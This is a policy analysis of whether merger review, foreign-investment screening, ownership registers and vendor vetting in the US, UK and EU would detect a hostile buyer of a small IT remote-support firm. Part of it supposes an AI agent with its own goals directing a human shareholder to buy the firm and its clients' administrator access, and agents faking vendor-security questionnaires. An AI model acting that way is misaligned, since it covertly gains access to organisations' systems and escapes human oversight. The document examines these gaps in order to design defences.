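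If the American shareholder actually controls the buyer, CFIUS has no authority over the sale, no matter how many systems the support firm can enter. The same is presumably true if the shareholder signs whatever an AI agent drafts. An agent is neither a citizen nor a company, so CFIUS would have to look for a foreign person who owns the buyer or directs the agent. Running the agent on a computer abroad probably wouldn't by itself make the buyer foreign.

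#### When a foreign buyer must file

Even a foreign buyer could probably buy the support firm without filing. Filing is mandatory mainly when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in one of the sensitive kinds of business, or when the target makes or designs critical technology that is subject to export controls. Remote support doesn't normally involve such technology, so a private foreign buyer could usually choose whether to file.

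Honest buyers often file anyway, because approval largely protects them from later action. The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. CFIUS can then investigate for another 45 days. If it still has concerns, it can ask the president to block the deal. Presidents have issued only 11 such orders, and two of those were never enforced.

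CFIUS reviewed 347 filings in 2025: 140 declarations and 207 notices. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that parties withdrew and refiled 37 notices within the year, so the filings covered at most 310 separate deals. Another law firm, Pillsbury (2026), describes the filings as 347 transactions.

#### Deals that nobody files

CFIUS can examine an unfiled deal at any time, even years after it closes. HSF Kramer reports that CFIUS identified "thousands" of potential unfiled deals in 2025 but looked more closely at only 90. It opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, CFIUS looked closely at fewer than one in 20.

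The numbers may understate what CFIUS can normally do, since Pillsbury attributes part of the decline from 2024 to staff shortages during lapses in government funding. But a small private sale would be hard to find in any year. CFIUS relies on sources such as news reports, commercial databases, classified information and tips from the public. A $400,000 sale might not appear in the news or in a database, so CFIUS may be most likely to learn of it from a technician or client who finds the new owner suspicious and knows about CFIUS.

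If CFIUS learned of the sale, which it might not, it would consider some of the relevant risks, because a 2022 executive order directs it to look at cybersecurity and Americans' sensitive data. It could also approve the sale on conditions, for example that the foreign owner never receives the administrator passwords. Agencies that monitor such agreements made 40 site visits in 2025, and HSF Kramer says the visits included tests of who could enter buildings and computer systems. Those tests would be a useful check on a vendor's new owner.

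### The UK's rules for sensitive sectors

Britain's National Security and Investment Act applies to British as well as foreign buyers and has no general minimum deal size, according to Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act*. Notification is mandatory in 17 sectors, such as defence, energy and data infrastructure. In those sectors, a buyer needs approval before its share of the ownership or votes rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%, as Paul Weiss' *UK government confirms changes to NSIA mandatory notification sectors* (2026) explains. The law firm Reed Smith notes that completing such a deal without approval is a crime.

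If the example took place in Britain, the buyer's nationality and the price would therefore not exempt the purchase from the rules. The main question would be whether the support firm worked in a listed sector. It might qualify because of its clients, since the list includes critical suppliers to the government and suppliers to the emergency services. A firm that served only dentists and accountants probably wouldn't qualify.

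#### The 2026 changes

In its March 2026 response to a consultation on the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK government kept a proposal to add certain managed service providers, a type of IT firm, to the data infrastructure sector. The changes still needed legislation and were pending on 8 September, when the law firm BCLP published *UK Investment Screening* (2026).

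The wording may still exclude the support firm. According to Mondaq's *UK launches consultation on changes to mandatory notification requirements*, the proposal covers managed service providers that offer or resell cloud infrastructure, such as rented servers, or cloud platforms on which customers run their own software. The sale of a firm that resells a few cloud servers might need approval, while the sale of one that only logs in to repair clients' computers might not, even if it has administrator rights at ten times as many businesses. The government could fix this by also covering providers with privileged access to customers' systems.

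Some respondents asked for a size threshold to exempt less important data centres. The government refused because a small data centre can be critical and one buyer could acquire many that were each below the threshold. The argument applies equally to the 335 support firms that could change hands without an American merger filing.

#### Would the reviewers object?

BCLP reports that officials received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. They cleared 95.6% of the deals they reviewed at the first stage and called in the other 54 for a closer look. They imposed conditions on eight deals and blocked one. British investors were involved in 72% of the accepted notifications and 52% of the deals called in, so the government does examine domestic buyers.

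In June 2026 the government blocked the Chinese company Shenzhen HYT from buying TTG Global Solutions, which supplies communications systems to government bodies, emergency services and critical infrastructure. One concern was the sensitive data that TTG held. The case resembles the support-firm example because the risk came from what the vendor could access. But Shenzhen HYT was a listed company with partial state ownership and known links to the Chinese state. Officials would have much less reason to object to a new British company with one unremarkable shareholder.

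A buyer could also ignore the rules. In the same year, 42 buyers applied for approval only after completing deals that required it in advance. The government fined none of them and prosecuted nobody for failing to notify. It asked them to show they had taken steps to prevent it happening again. This may be a sensible response to honest mistakes, but it does little to deter a hostile buyer.

Undoing a purchase can also take too long to protect customers, because a hostile owner of a support firm could copy every client's files long before a forced sale was completed. A company backed by Chinese state-affiliated investors bought 80.2% of FTDI, a British semiconductor business, in December 2021, just before the Act came into force. The government called in the deal for review in November 2023 and ordered a sale a year later, but did not approve a new buyer until July 2026.

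### The revised EU rules

A new European Union regulation strengthens the rules on foreign investment by requiring every member state to screen investments in a minimum set of sensitive sectors, including digital infrastructure and artificial intelligence. It came into force on 16 July 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026), but won't fully apply until 17 January 2028. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) reports that each state will still make its own decisions.

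The rules also cover foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary in the EU. If an American set up a company in Ireland to buy an Irish support firm, the purchase would count as foreign, provided the authorities knew who owned the buyer. They would then have to decide whether remote support was digital infrastructure. If an Irish citizen owned the buyer, the EU's minimum rules wouldn't apply. Member states can adopt broader rules (Paul Weiss, *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation*, 2026), so they could cover domestic buyers, as Britain does.

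Every member state must also be able to examine unreported deals. According to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026), the period for doing so will be at least 15 months and at most five years. Fifteen months may be too short, because a period of that length would have had at most a few months left when Essential Plugin's buyer used the backdoor. Member states could choose the full five years for vendors with privileged access.

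| Rules | What brings a deal under review | The $400,000 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| US merger review | Deal value and sometimes the parties' size | Far too small |
| CFIUS | Foreign control, or some smaller foreign investments | Outside if the buyer is American; filing probably voluntary if foreign |
| UK Act, for a British version | A listed sector, whatever the buyer's nationality | Perhaps covered after the planned changes, if the firm resells cloud services |
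| EU regulation, for an EU version | A foreign investor and a sensitive sector | Outside the minimum rules if the buyer is domestic; uncertain if foreign |

### Reviewing deals by the access they transfer

A better test for the support firm would be how much access the buyer gains. A law could require notification when a target has privileged access at 100 or more organisations, or at even one hospital, power company or government agency. The purchase in the example would then need a filing regardless of price or buyer. The right number is debatable, but a support firm should be able to count its clients easily, since its management software lists every computer it looks after.

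Parts of this idea already exist in Britain. The government plans to cover firms that maintain certain equipment where undersea cables come ashore, but only if the work requires network access. A UK consultation document published by the trade association techUK also mentions outside security, installation and maintenance firms "having access to data infrastructure facilities and sensitive data". A general test would extend this approach to all vendors with privileged access.

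The law would have to cover asset sales as well as share sales. Otherwise a buyer could purchase only a company's client contracts, management server and passwords. It should also add up purchases by the same owner, so that nobody could stay below a limit of 100 clients by buying ten firms with 90 each. No acquisition rule would help if an agent won the 200 contracts itself by offering a lower price.

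In the United States, such a review would probably need a new law. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act lets the FTC require information necessary to judge whether a deal breaks competition law, and a list of administrator accounts is rarely relevant to that. Congress can require more, as it did in 2022 when it made companies report subsidies from certain foreign entities. It could also give the job to an agency that already deals with computer security, which would be better placed than competition lawyers to judge which systems a vendor can reach.

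#### The cost of checking small deals

The main objection is that officials would examine a great many harmless deals to find very few threats. British data partly support this, with one deal blocked in a year of 1,324 notifications. BCLP says the steady rise in filings strengthens concerns that the system covers too many harmless deals. Reed Smith similarly warns that the planned changes could bring in even small transactions because there is no minimum size.

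The Texas court raised the same problem when it struck down the longer merger form. The FTC could not name one illegal merger in the 46 years of the old form that the new one would have prevented. The court estimated that the new form would cost companies about $139 million more a year and concluded that the FTC hadn't shown enough benefit to justify it. A review aimed at AI agents would be even harder to justify because its supporters have no known case to cite. They would do better to rely on cases with human buyers, such as Essential Plugin, and design a review that covers any hostile buyer.

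The price of a full merger filing would be hard to justify for a small firm. The lowest filing fee is $35,000, according to Olshan's *Federal District Court Strikes Down FTC's Recently Amended Hart-Scott-Rodino Filing Form* (2026). That is almost 9% of the $400,000 purchase price. The FTC estimated that the old form takes an average of 37 hours to prepare. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour, that adds $14,800.

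Suppose 2,000 support firms are sold each year, two of them to hostile buyers, and a review catches one of the two but wrongly flags 5% of the honest buyers. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the costs compare. Officials would flag about 100 honest buyers for each hostile one they caught. Even without a filing fee, the paperwork would cost about $30 million a year. To justify that cost, stopping one hostile owner would have to prevent at least $30 million in harm, or about $150,000 for each of the firm's 200 clients. A review might be worth that if the buyer planned to lock every client's files and demand a ransom, but not if the buyer only wanted to send spam.

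A short notice would be much cheaper. It could list the new owner, the source of the money and the kinds of access involved. If each took two hours to prepare, 2,000 notices would cost $1.6 million a year. Even if they exposed only one hostile buyer every five years, the cost would be $8 million per hostile buyer found, or $40,000 per client. The sale could go ahead after, say, ten days unless an official objected. The delay would hardly matter to most honest sellers, and officials could keep the power to reopen the deal later.

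Full review could then cover only firms with access to hospitals, utilities or government systems, where one hostile owner could do much more damage. For other firms, the notice could also go to their clients, who know better than officials what the firm can reach on their computers.

The short notice seems the better place to start, partly because the Texas court also criticised the FTC for not considering less burdensome alternatives. Its main weakness is that a hostile buyer could name a real American with no criminal record on it. An official with ten days and no way to check who was behind that person would probably allow the sale.

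## Would ownership registers show who or what controls the buyer?

An official who received a short notice of the sale would see an American shareholder's name and want to know whether the shareholder was acting for someone else. Ownership registers are meant to show this by recording a company's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, whoever holds the shares on paper. An honest entry could reveal a criminal or a foreign intelligence service behind the buyer of the remote-support firm, but not an AI agent, because only a human can be a beneficial owner. In 2025, the US government also stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to its register.

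### How the rules identify an owner

Most countries' rules follow the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. Those standards set out a process of up to three steps for identifying a company's owner.

The first step in identifying a company's beneficial owners is to find anyone whose ownership stake reaches a threshold, which countries can set at 25% or lower. Indirect stakes count too, and one common method calculates them by multiplying the percentages along the ownership chain. By this method, someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a support firm has a 30% stake in the firm, enough to count as a beneficial owner.

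Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the threshold, so the second step is to look for control by other means. One of the five might have the right to appoint the directors, or a lender might be able to veto every large decision. If this step finds nobody either, the third step is to record a senior manager, who may own none of the company but gives the authorities someone to contact.

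The US definition combines the first two steps. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, a beneficial owner is any individual who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises "substantial control" over it, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. A company can therefore have several beneficial owners, some of whom hold no shares.

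### Why an agent's company would still report a human

If a criminal uses an AI agent to run a company, the criminal is the beneficial owner, just as if an employee had done the work. The definition covers this case well, but the criminal's name will appear in the register only if nobody lies about who owns the company.

If the agent has a goal of its own, the register can be misleading even if nobody lies. Suppose the new company's American shareholder owns all of it and signs whatever the agent drafts. The company truthfully reports the shareholder, who meets the ownership test. It has no one else to report under the control test, because the agent isn't an individual.

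The rules on nominees, people or companies that hold shares or a position on behalf of someone else, have the same gap. Since 2022, the Task Force's standard has required countries to make nominees disclose who instructs them. But it defines the instructing party as an individual or a legal person, so a nominee shareholder who takes instructions from software has no one to disclose.

The register would not identify the agent, but the shareholder's name would still be useful. The shareholder can legally dismiss the agent, keep the profits or sell the firm, so the agent would need the shareholder's continued cooperation. Investigators could also ask the shareholder where the money came from and who suggested the purchase.

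A company with no human owner, like the memberless one Shawn Bayern described, would be easier to notice if it reported honestly. Under the third step it would have to name a senior manager, and if software did that job too, it might have nobody to name. A blank entry ought to attract attention, so anyone trying to avoid that would find a human to name.

### The end of US company reporting

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. Companies began reporting their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in January 2024. The rule originally covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United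 States, and it made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026.

Bisanz and colleagues put the number of companies still covered at about 20,000, all foreign, while Gaskin (2026), in *Has the CTA Saga Finally Ended?*, gives 28,000. By either count, about 99.9% of the companies originally covered are now exempt.

#### Treasury's reasons

The Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies only if their reporting would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to law enforcement and national security agencies. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must also agree in writing, and both did.

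Treasury's main argument is cost. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) repeats the agency's earlier estimate that companies would spend $21.7 billion on labour for first reports in the first year, or roughly $680 each. It also argues that the vast majority of small American businesses are legitimate, that foreign companies pose greater risks, and that banks still collect ownership information when a company opens an account. In Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent said the final rule would help small businesses "without compromising our national security".

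The first-year figure overstates the continuing burden, because existing companies would have had to file a first report only once. FinCEN expected later years to cost $5.6 billion each, about $175 per company, which is still a lot of money for a register of mostly honest businesses. Although FinCEN estimated the cost in detail, it acknowledged that it had not done the analysis needed to value the information, and that its estimates of the benefit so far were partly speculative.

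The exemption for American companies also depends on where a company was formed, regardless of who owns it. A French company that registers to do business in Ohio must report its French owners. If the same owners form a company in Ohio instead, they report nothing, so anyone who wants to hide their ownership can form the company in the United States.

#### The critics' reply

Nelson Bunn, executive director of the National District Attorneys Association, said the Treasury rule "significantly hindered" prosecutors investigating American shell companies. FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, quotes him in *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections*. The coalition argues that foreign criminals commonly use American companies and that the rule ignores domestic criminals.

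Transparency International U.S.'s *Treasury Rule Enables Drug Cartels and Corrupt Officials to Launder Money* (2026) cites the Zheng drug-trafficking organisation, which used front companies in Massachusetts to receive, repackage and redistribute fentanyl. The case shows that criminals use American companies, but it is weaker evidence that ownership reporting would have stopped the group, since a trafficker might have filed a false report or none.

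GAO looked at cases involving shell companies and concluded that the exemption might allow the risks to continue. It recommended that the Treasury identify ways to fill the gap in ownership information, but the Treasury disagreed. GAO's later review, *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026), found that the final rule took effect immediately although the law required a 60-day delay.

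On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption. They argue that FinCEN had no authority to exempt nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If they win, American companies may have to report again. The Act itself faces a constitutional challenge. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, a federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and the challengers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

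The Task Force visited the United States in March 2026 to evaluate it, a year after the first exemption (FATF (2026)). Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026) reports that it rated the transparency of company ownership "Low" and placed the country under closer monitoring. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that the Task Force considers these gaps a vulnerability in the US financial system. In 2024 the Task Force had raised the country's grade for its ownership laws to "largely compliant" because of the Act. That grade measures what the law requires, while the 2026 rating measures how well the system works, so the two don't by themselves show how much US transparency has worsened.

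#### Deleting the old reports

FinCEN also plans to delete what American companies and individuals have already reported. It will search the database once and remove entries linked to, for example, a US passport or driving licence. Information about Americans in reports filed after 10 February 2027 will stay. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says the deletion is due to finish by February 2027. The states suing want the court to stop it, arguing it would break federal record-keeping rules. Sidley says it is unclear whether FinCEN has started.

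Old register entries could help investigators in a case like Essential Plugin's, where they worked backwards from the damage to the sale. If a company reported its owner in 2024 and was sold in 2025, the 2024 report would name the previous owner, whom investigators could ask about the buyer. After the deletion, they would have to identify the previous owner some other way.

A vendor's customers lose much less directly, because they could never see the register. The Treasury had given six law enforcement agencies access, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). Even at its fullest, the US register would have been more useful for finding a hostile owner after an attack than for warning customers beforehand.

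### What remains in the United States

Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still file with FinCEN within 30 days. They report only their foreign owners, so a foreign company owned entirely by Americans files a report that lists no owners.

#### Bank customer checks

Banks now do more of the checking on who owns and runs a company. A FinCEN rule issued in 2016 generally requires a bank opening an account for a company to identify and verify the people who own at least 25% of it, along with one person with significant responsibility for running it. The buyer of the remote-support firm would probably face this check, because a new company needs an account to pay the seller. A bank can also ask where the money came from, and the answer often reveals more than a name does.

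The check is less likely to catch a change of control at a firm that already has an account. In February 2026 FinCEN relaxed the rule, so a bank may now check only when a company opens its first account there, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the information it has, or when its own risk procedures call for another check. If the support firm keeps its account after the sale, the new owner may not have to fill in any forms. A careful bank might notice that different people were approving payments, but it would see much the same thing if a small firm changed its bookkeeper.

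Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to check their customers' answers against FinCEN's database. The American Bankers Association says that banks alone cannot carry the burden of identifying the owners of high-risk companies (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Banks have an interest in sharing that burden, but they are right that a second source would help, because a bank that has only the customer's own form and documents has little chance of discovering an owner the customer leaves out.

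FinCEN says it must now revise the 2016 rule. The agency could require banks to repeat the ownership check whenever a company with privileged access to other organisations' systems is sold. The company would have to tell the bank about the sale, and giving a bank a false answer can itself be a crime.

#### State records

Most states require companies to file reports that may name their directors, managers or members. GAO notes that these people may not own or control the company, and that states require different information. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, New York's LLC Transparency Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies only to LLCs formed outside the United States and registered in New York, so it does not cover an ordinary American buyer.

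In June 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked the United States to make accurate and up-to-date ownership information available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026). Bank and state records each contain part of that information, but nobody is responsible for combining them.

### Britain's public register

Britain has published a register of "people with significant control" since 2016, and anyone can search it for free. It covers people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its directors, or otherwise have significant influence or control over it. A company with no such person must say so publicly, rather than name a manager in the owner's place as it would under the Task Force's third step.

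For years Companies House, the government agency that keeps the register, accepted almost anything companies filed. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 owners listed as under two years old, and five people listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them. These entries stood out because they were implausible, but a false entry naming a 45-year-old with one company would have looked normal.

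Since 18 November 2025, new directors and people with significant control have had to verify their identities, and existing ones had to do so over a transition period of about a year. They can use a government website, which compares a photo of them with an identity document, or an authorised firm such as an accountant. This should stop people from inventing an owner and make it harder to use someone else's name without permission.

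An identity check does little to stop a willing nominee, because it establishes that the person exists and agreed to appear, but not that they make the decisions. Vong, who lent his real identity to a programmer in China, would have passed. Helpers in the North Korean schemes sometimes earned only a few thousand dollars, so a nominee need not be expensive.

### The EU's new rules

The European Union will apply a common set of ownership rules from 10 July 2027. A stake of 25% or more will count as ownership, and the European Commission can lower the threshold to 15% for types of company it considers riskier. Companies will have to look for control by other means even after finding someone with a large enough stake. This improves on taking the three steps in order, because the search will no longer stop at a nominee who holds all the shares. A company that finds no owner will have to explain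 why and name its senior managers.

Public access to ownership registers is narrower in the EU than in Britain. A 2018 EU law opened the registers to the general public, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision in November 2022. The court held that letting anyone look up an owner's personal details seriously interfered with the owner's privacy, and that the EU had not shown this was strictly necessary. Several countries then closed their registers to the public.

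Under the replacement law, people with a legitimate interest can still get access to ownership registers. Journalists and campaign groups that work on financial crime qualify. So can someone who is about to do business with a company and wants to avoid a connection to money laundering or the crimes behind it. A customer considering a new vendor might therefore qualify, but one whose existing vendor has just been sold might have to argue that it qualifies, and would first have to know about the sale. Countries could solve this by giving a vendor's current customers automatic access and an alert when its owner changes.

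| | Who must report | Who can see the owners | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign companies registered in a state, for their foreign owners only | Authorised agencies | By banks, mainly when a company opens its first account |
| Britain | Most companies | Anyone | By Companies House or an authorised firm |
| European Union, from July 2027 | Most companies | Authorities, and people with a legitimate interest | Varies by country |

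### How accurate are registers?

Nobody seems to have measured how often a plausible entry is false, and it would be hard to do. A researcher can count entries that list a toddler as an owner or leave out an address, but can't tell from a form whether an adult shareholder takes orders from somebody else. Studies of register quality therefore mostly find careless entries. Global Witness's findings are good evidence that nobody was checking the entries in 2018, but weak evidence of how many British companies had hidden owners.

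The Task Force reported in 2022 that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws on company ownership, but that fewer than one in ten were achieving good results in practice.

Accurate entries may not give a warning either. The buyer of Display Widgets used a registered British company, so a customer who looked it up would have had no reason to worry.

### The buyer of the remote-support firm

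In the US version of the example, the new company was formed in the United States, so it does not report its ownership to FinCEN, even if a foreign intelligence service directs its American shareholder. Its bank would ask for the shareholder's name and the tax authority would require a responsible party, but the 200 client businesses could not see either record. If the purchase took place in Britain, the shareholder would have to verify their identity, and the support firm would have to report its new owner to Companies House within 14 days. Clients could look up the buying company and then its shareholder, and those who had signed up for the register's free email alerts would be notified of the filing. But if the shareholder was a nominee for a criminal, the register would show the nominee's name instead of the criminal's. If the shareholder simply signed what an AI agent drafted, the shareholder's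 name would be correct in both countries' records, but neither country's records would mention the agent.

### Recording when an AI agent manages a company

Delaware's draft law would put an AI manager on the public record, but only for companies that choose the new legal form. A general disclosure rule would have to cover ordinary companies too.

British law already recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. Parliament could build on this by requiring a company to disclose when its directors or controlling shareholders routinely follow the instructions of an AI system. The test would be based on usual practice, so a company could not avoid disclosure by having a human sign every document. If a director had signed all 500 contracts that an agent drafted in a year, most of them within a minute, the company would have to disclose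 the agent. The Task Force could make a matching change to its nominee rules, so that nominees who take instructions from software would have to disclose it.

The hard part is deciding what counts as an AI manager. A rule that covered every shop whose software reorders paper overnight would fill the register with meaningless entries. The rule could instead cover only companies where an agent can in practice decide to buy another company, sign contracts above a set value or change who has access to customers' systems. The entry would name the agent's developer and a human who can shut it down. The power to change access matters most to the support firm's clients, because it covers the administrator accounts on their computers.

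A hostile owner would probably not report the agent. The rule would still make that omission an offence, and after an attack, prosecutors might find it easier to prove than the owner's intentions, because the agent's emails and drafts would show who had been making the decisions. The threat of prosecution has little effect on an agent acting alone, but it would give the human who signs for the agent a reason to refuse. At present, that person may not be breaking any reporting rule.

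In the United States, FinCEN could add a question about AI management to the form that companies fill in at the bank, since it has to revise the bank rule anyway. Asking all 32 million companies directly would take more time, about 2.7 million hours a year if each spent five minutes on the question, and nearly all would answer no. Adding it to the short notice for sales of firms with privileged access would take 167 hours for 2,000 sales. But an owner can also hand a company over to an agent months after buying it, so firms with privileged access should answer again every year and tell their customers when the answer changes.

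## Would a customer's vendor vetting catch it?

Ordinary vendor vetting would probably miss the sale of the remote-support firm. Most of its 200 clients will have checked the firm, if at all, before signing, when it had an honest owner. Vetting is more likely to work against a newcomer who bids for the work, because the client is already asking questions and can hire someone else.

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST SP 800-161, is the most detailed public guide to these checks. It is meant for organisations much larger than a dental practice. According to Rescana, which sells vendor-risk software, the guide separates decisions about the whole organisation, each business function and each computer system. A company might accept a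 risky supplier for a minor tool but refuse the same supplier for a system it can't work without. In a dental practice, one person makes all these decisions, and the most useful thing to find out is which vendors can change the practice's systems or read its patients' records.

### What each check takes on trust

The guide builds on twelve supply-chain controls, SR-1 to SR-12. Under *SR-6 Supplier Assessments and Reviews*, a customer reviews each supplier's security, any "foreign ownership, control or influence", and how well the supplier checks its own suppliers. Coop, the supermarket chain that closed shops because a supplier used Kaseya's software, would have needed the review of how that supplier checked its own suppliers.

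An ownership check before signing can expose a vendor that doesn't exist, or one whose owner has a known criminal record, but it doesn't verify that the named owner makes the decisions. Because SR-6 mentions only foreign ownership, a client could follow it and never ask about an American nominee or an AI agent. The client also chooses how often to repeat the review. If it reviews vendors every three years, a sale will on average come a year and a half before the next review, and Essential Plugin's buyer needed only about a year.

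Next, a client can ask for evidence of the vendor's security, such as questionnaire answers, penetration test results or an auditor's report on how well the vendor followed its own procedures over the past year. This evidence can reveal that a vendor shares passwords or never installs patches. But it covers how well the vendor keeps outsiders out, so a hostile owner could truthfully report excellent security.

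A contract can require the vendor to tell the customer about a change of ownership, but the customer would still depend on the vendor's new owner to send the notice. Control SR-8 covers agreements to notify customers of compromises and audit results, and it leaves a space for other information the customer wants, which could include changes of ownership.

Limits on access depend much less on the supplier's honesty. Hyperproof, another software company that summarises the guide, says customers should manage suppliers' access to prevent unauthorised release, modification or destruction of information. But these limits work only if they are set narrowly enough, as the contractor's overly broad credentials in the Mythos Preview case suggest.

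Monitoring can catch a vendor doing something new, such as opening payroll files at midnight, but it works badly when the misuse looks like the vendor's normal work. If the support firm's new owner copied the backups of all 200 clients, each client would see one ordinary backup. The company that stores the backups, or the maker of the firm's management software, would see 200 copies leaving at once. Clients could ask the firm to use suppliers that alert clients directly about bulk copying.

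### Do questionnaires predict breaches?

There is little good evidence on this, and much of it comes from companies that sell alternatives to questionnaires. In a 2020 survey of vendor-risk professionals by the security-ratings company RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, only about a third said they believed vendors' questionnaire answers. The survey measured trust in the answers, which may differ from their accuracy.

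The insurance broker Marsh McLennan had better data. In 2023 it compared organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims, and found that some answers were linked to fewer incidents. One of the strongest links was for "hardening", which means switching off features and settings that an attacker could use. But insurance applicants have a reason to be honest, because an insurer may refuse to pay if an answer was false. A vendor trying to win a contract has more to gain from exaggerating. The result supports asking vendors a few concrete questions about their security, but it doesn't help customers spot a hostile owner.

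A vendor's answers can be very far from the truth. MORSECORP, a US defence contractor, told the government in 2021 that it scored 104 on a security scale that runs from −203 to 110. In 2022, a consultant it hired put the score at −142. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. A customer reading the reported score would have thought the company's security was nearly perfect. Prosecutors presumably chose a bad example, so the case is weak evidence about the typical contractor.

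AI agents make written answers even less informative. An agent can answer 300 questions consistently and draft matching security policies, whether or not anyone at the vendor follows them. A live demonstration is harder to fake. For example, a client could ask the support firm's technician to show on a call how the firm would remove a departing employee's access.

Vendors also spend a lot of time answering questionnaires. If each of the 200 clients sent its own and each took five hours, the support firm would spend 1,000 hours a year on them, or half of one employee's working year. One standard set of answers, updated yearly and whenever the owner changes, would take perhaps ten hours. NIST's fillable assessment questionnaire could serve as a starting point.

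### What the law requires

Several laws now require some vendor checks, but most either exempt small vendors or leave out domestic ownership.

| Rules | Who must follow them | What they require about ownership | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for cleared contractors | Companies with access to classified information | Report foreign interests and any change of control | In force |
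| CMMC | Defence contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information | Nothing | Self-assessment only; wider outside certification suspended |
| Justice Department data rule | US organisations that give access to large sets of sensitive data | Check for ties to six countries | In force since April 2025 |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Record the vendor's ultimate parent company | In force since January 2025 |
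| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | No general check on vendors' owners | National laws due in 2024; Ireland published its bill in 2026 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Medium and large managed service providers, among others | Report directors but not owners, in the original text | Not yet law |

#### US defence contractors

The strictest rules apply to companies cleared to handle classified information. These companies must declare foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income, and tell the government when they start negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer. They must also report changes of control that involve only Americans. Their senior official and security officer need personal clearances, which require a background investigation.

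An investigator who interviews the new boss's associates and examines the boss's finances might well notice a nominee. But if the buyer kept the old managers, the shareholder might be the only new party to investigate. These rules wouldn't apply to the support firm if it served only dentists and accountants. In 2019 Congress told the Defense Department to also collect beneficial ownership information for unclassified contracts above $5 million, but it generally exempted commercial products and services.

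Many more contractors come under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. SecurityWeek explains that Level 2 has 110 security requirements and that Level 3 adds 24 more for contractors facing the most capable attackers. None of these requirements concerns who owns the contractor. A merger that substantially changes a contractor's network can require a new assessment, but a sale of shares that doesn't change the network probably doesn't.

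Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that the Pentagon expected 35% of the defence industry to need a Level 2 assessment by an outside body. Most of these assessments were due to start on 10 November 2026, but on 13 July the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, suspended them and kept only self-assessment. According to Byte Back (2026), officials were also told to remove outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. The pause was still in place when Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* examined the 997 responses to the department's request for comments.

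The reasons for the pause matter for any scheme that would cover small vendors. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) mentions an estimated cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion. The Pentagon had earlier estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, versus about $37,000 for a self-assessment. The outside assessment would cost more than a quarter of the support firm's $400,000 sale price.

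Reed Smith's *CMMC slows down* adds that, according to Small Business Administration data, the costs had discouraged some innovative companies from taking part. With the pause, the government again has to rely mostly on contractors' own scores, which is the problem MORSECORP illustrates. Auditing a random sample would be a cheaper compromise. If assessors visited 5% of contractors each year and penalties were large, a false score would be risky for any company that planned to stay in business.

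#### Sensitive data and foreign ties

The Justice Department's 2025 data-security rule restricts vendor, employment and investment agreements that would give access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data to people or companies tied to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. An organisation can sign such an agreement only if it follows federal security requirements, which are meant to keep the foreign party from seeing usable data. Since October 2025, it has also needed procedures to verify its vendors' identities.

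The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 people. If each of the support firm's 200 clients were a dental practice with 2,000 patients, no single practice's contract would reach that threshold. But a Russian who bought the firm would gain access to 400,000 patients' records, so the purchase itself would probably count as a restricted investment agreement.

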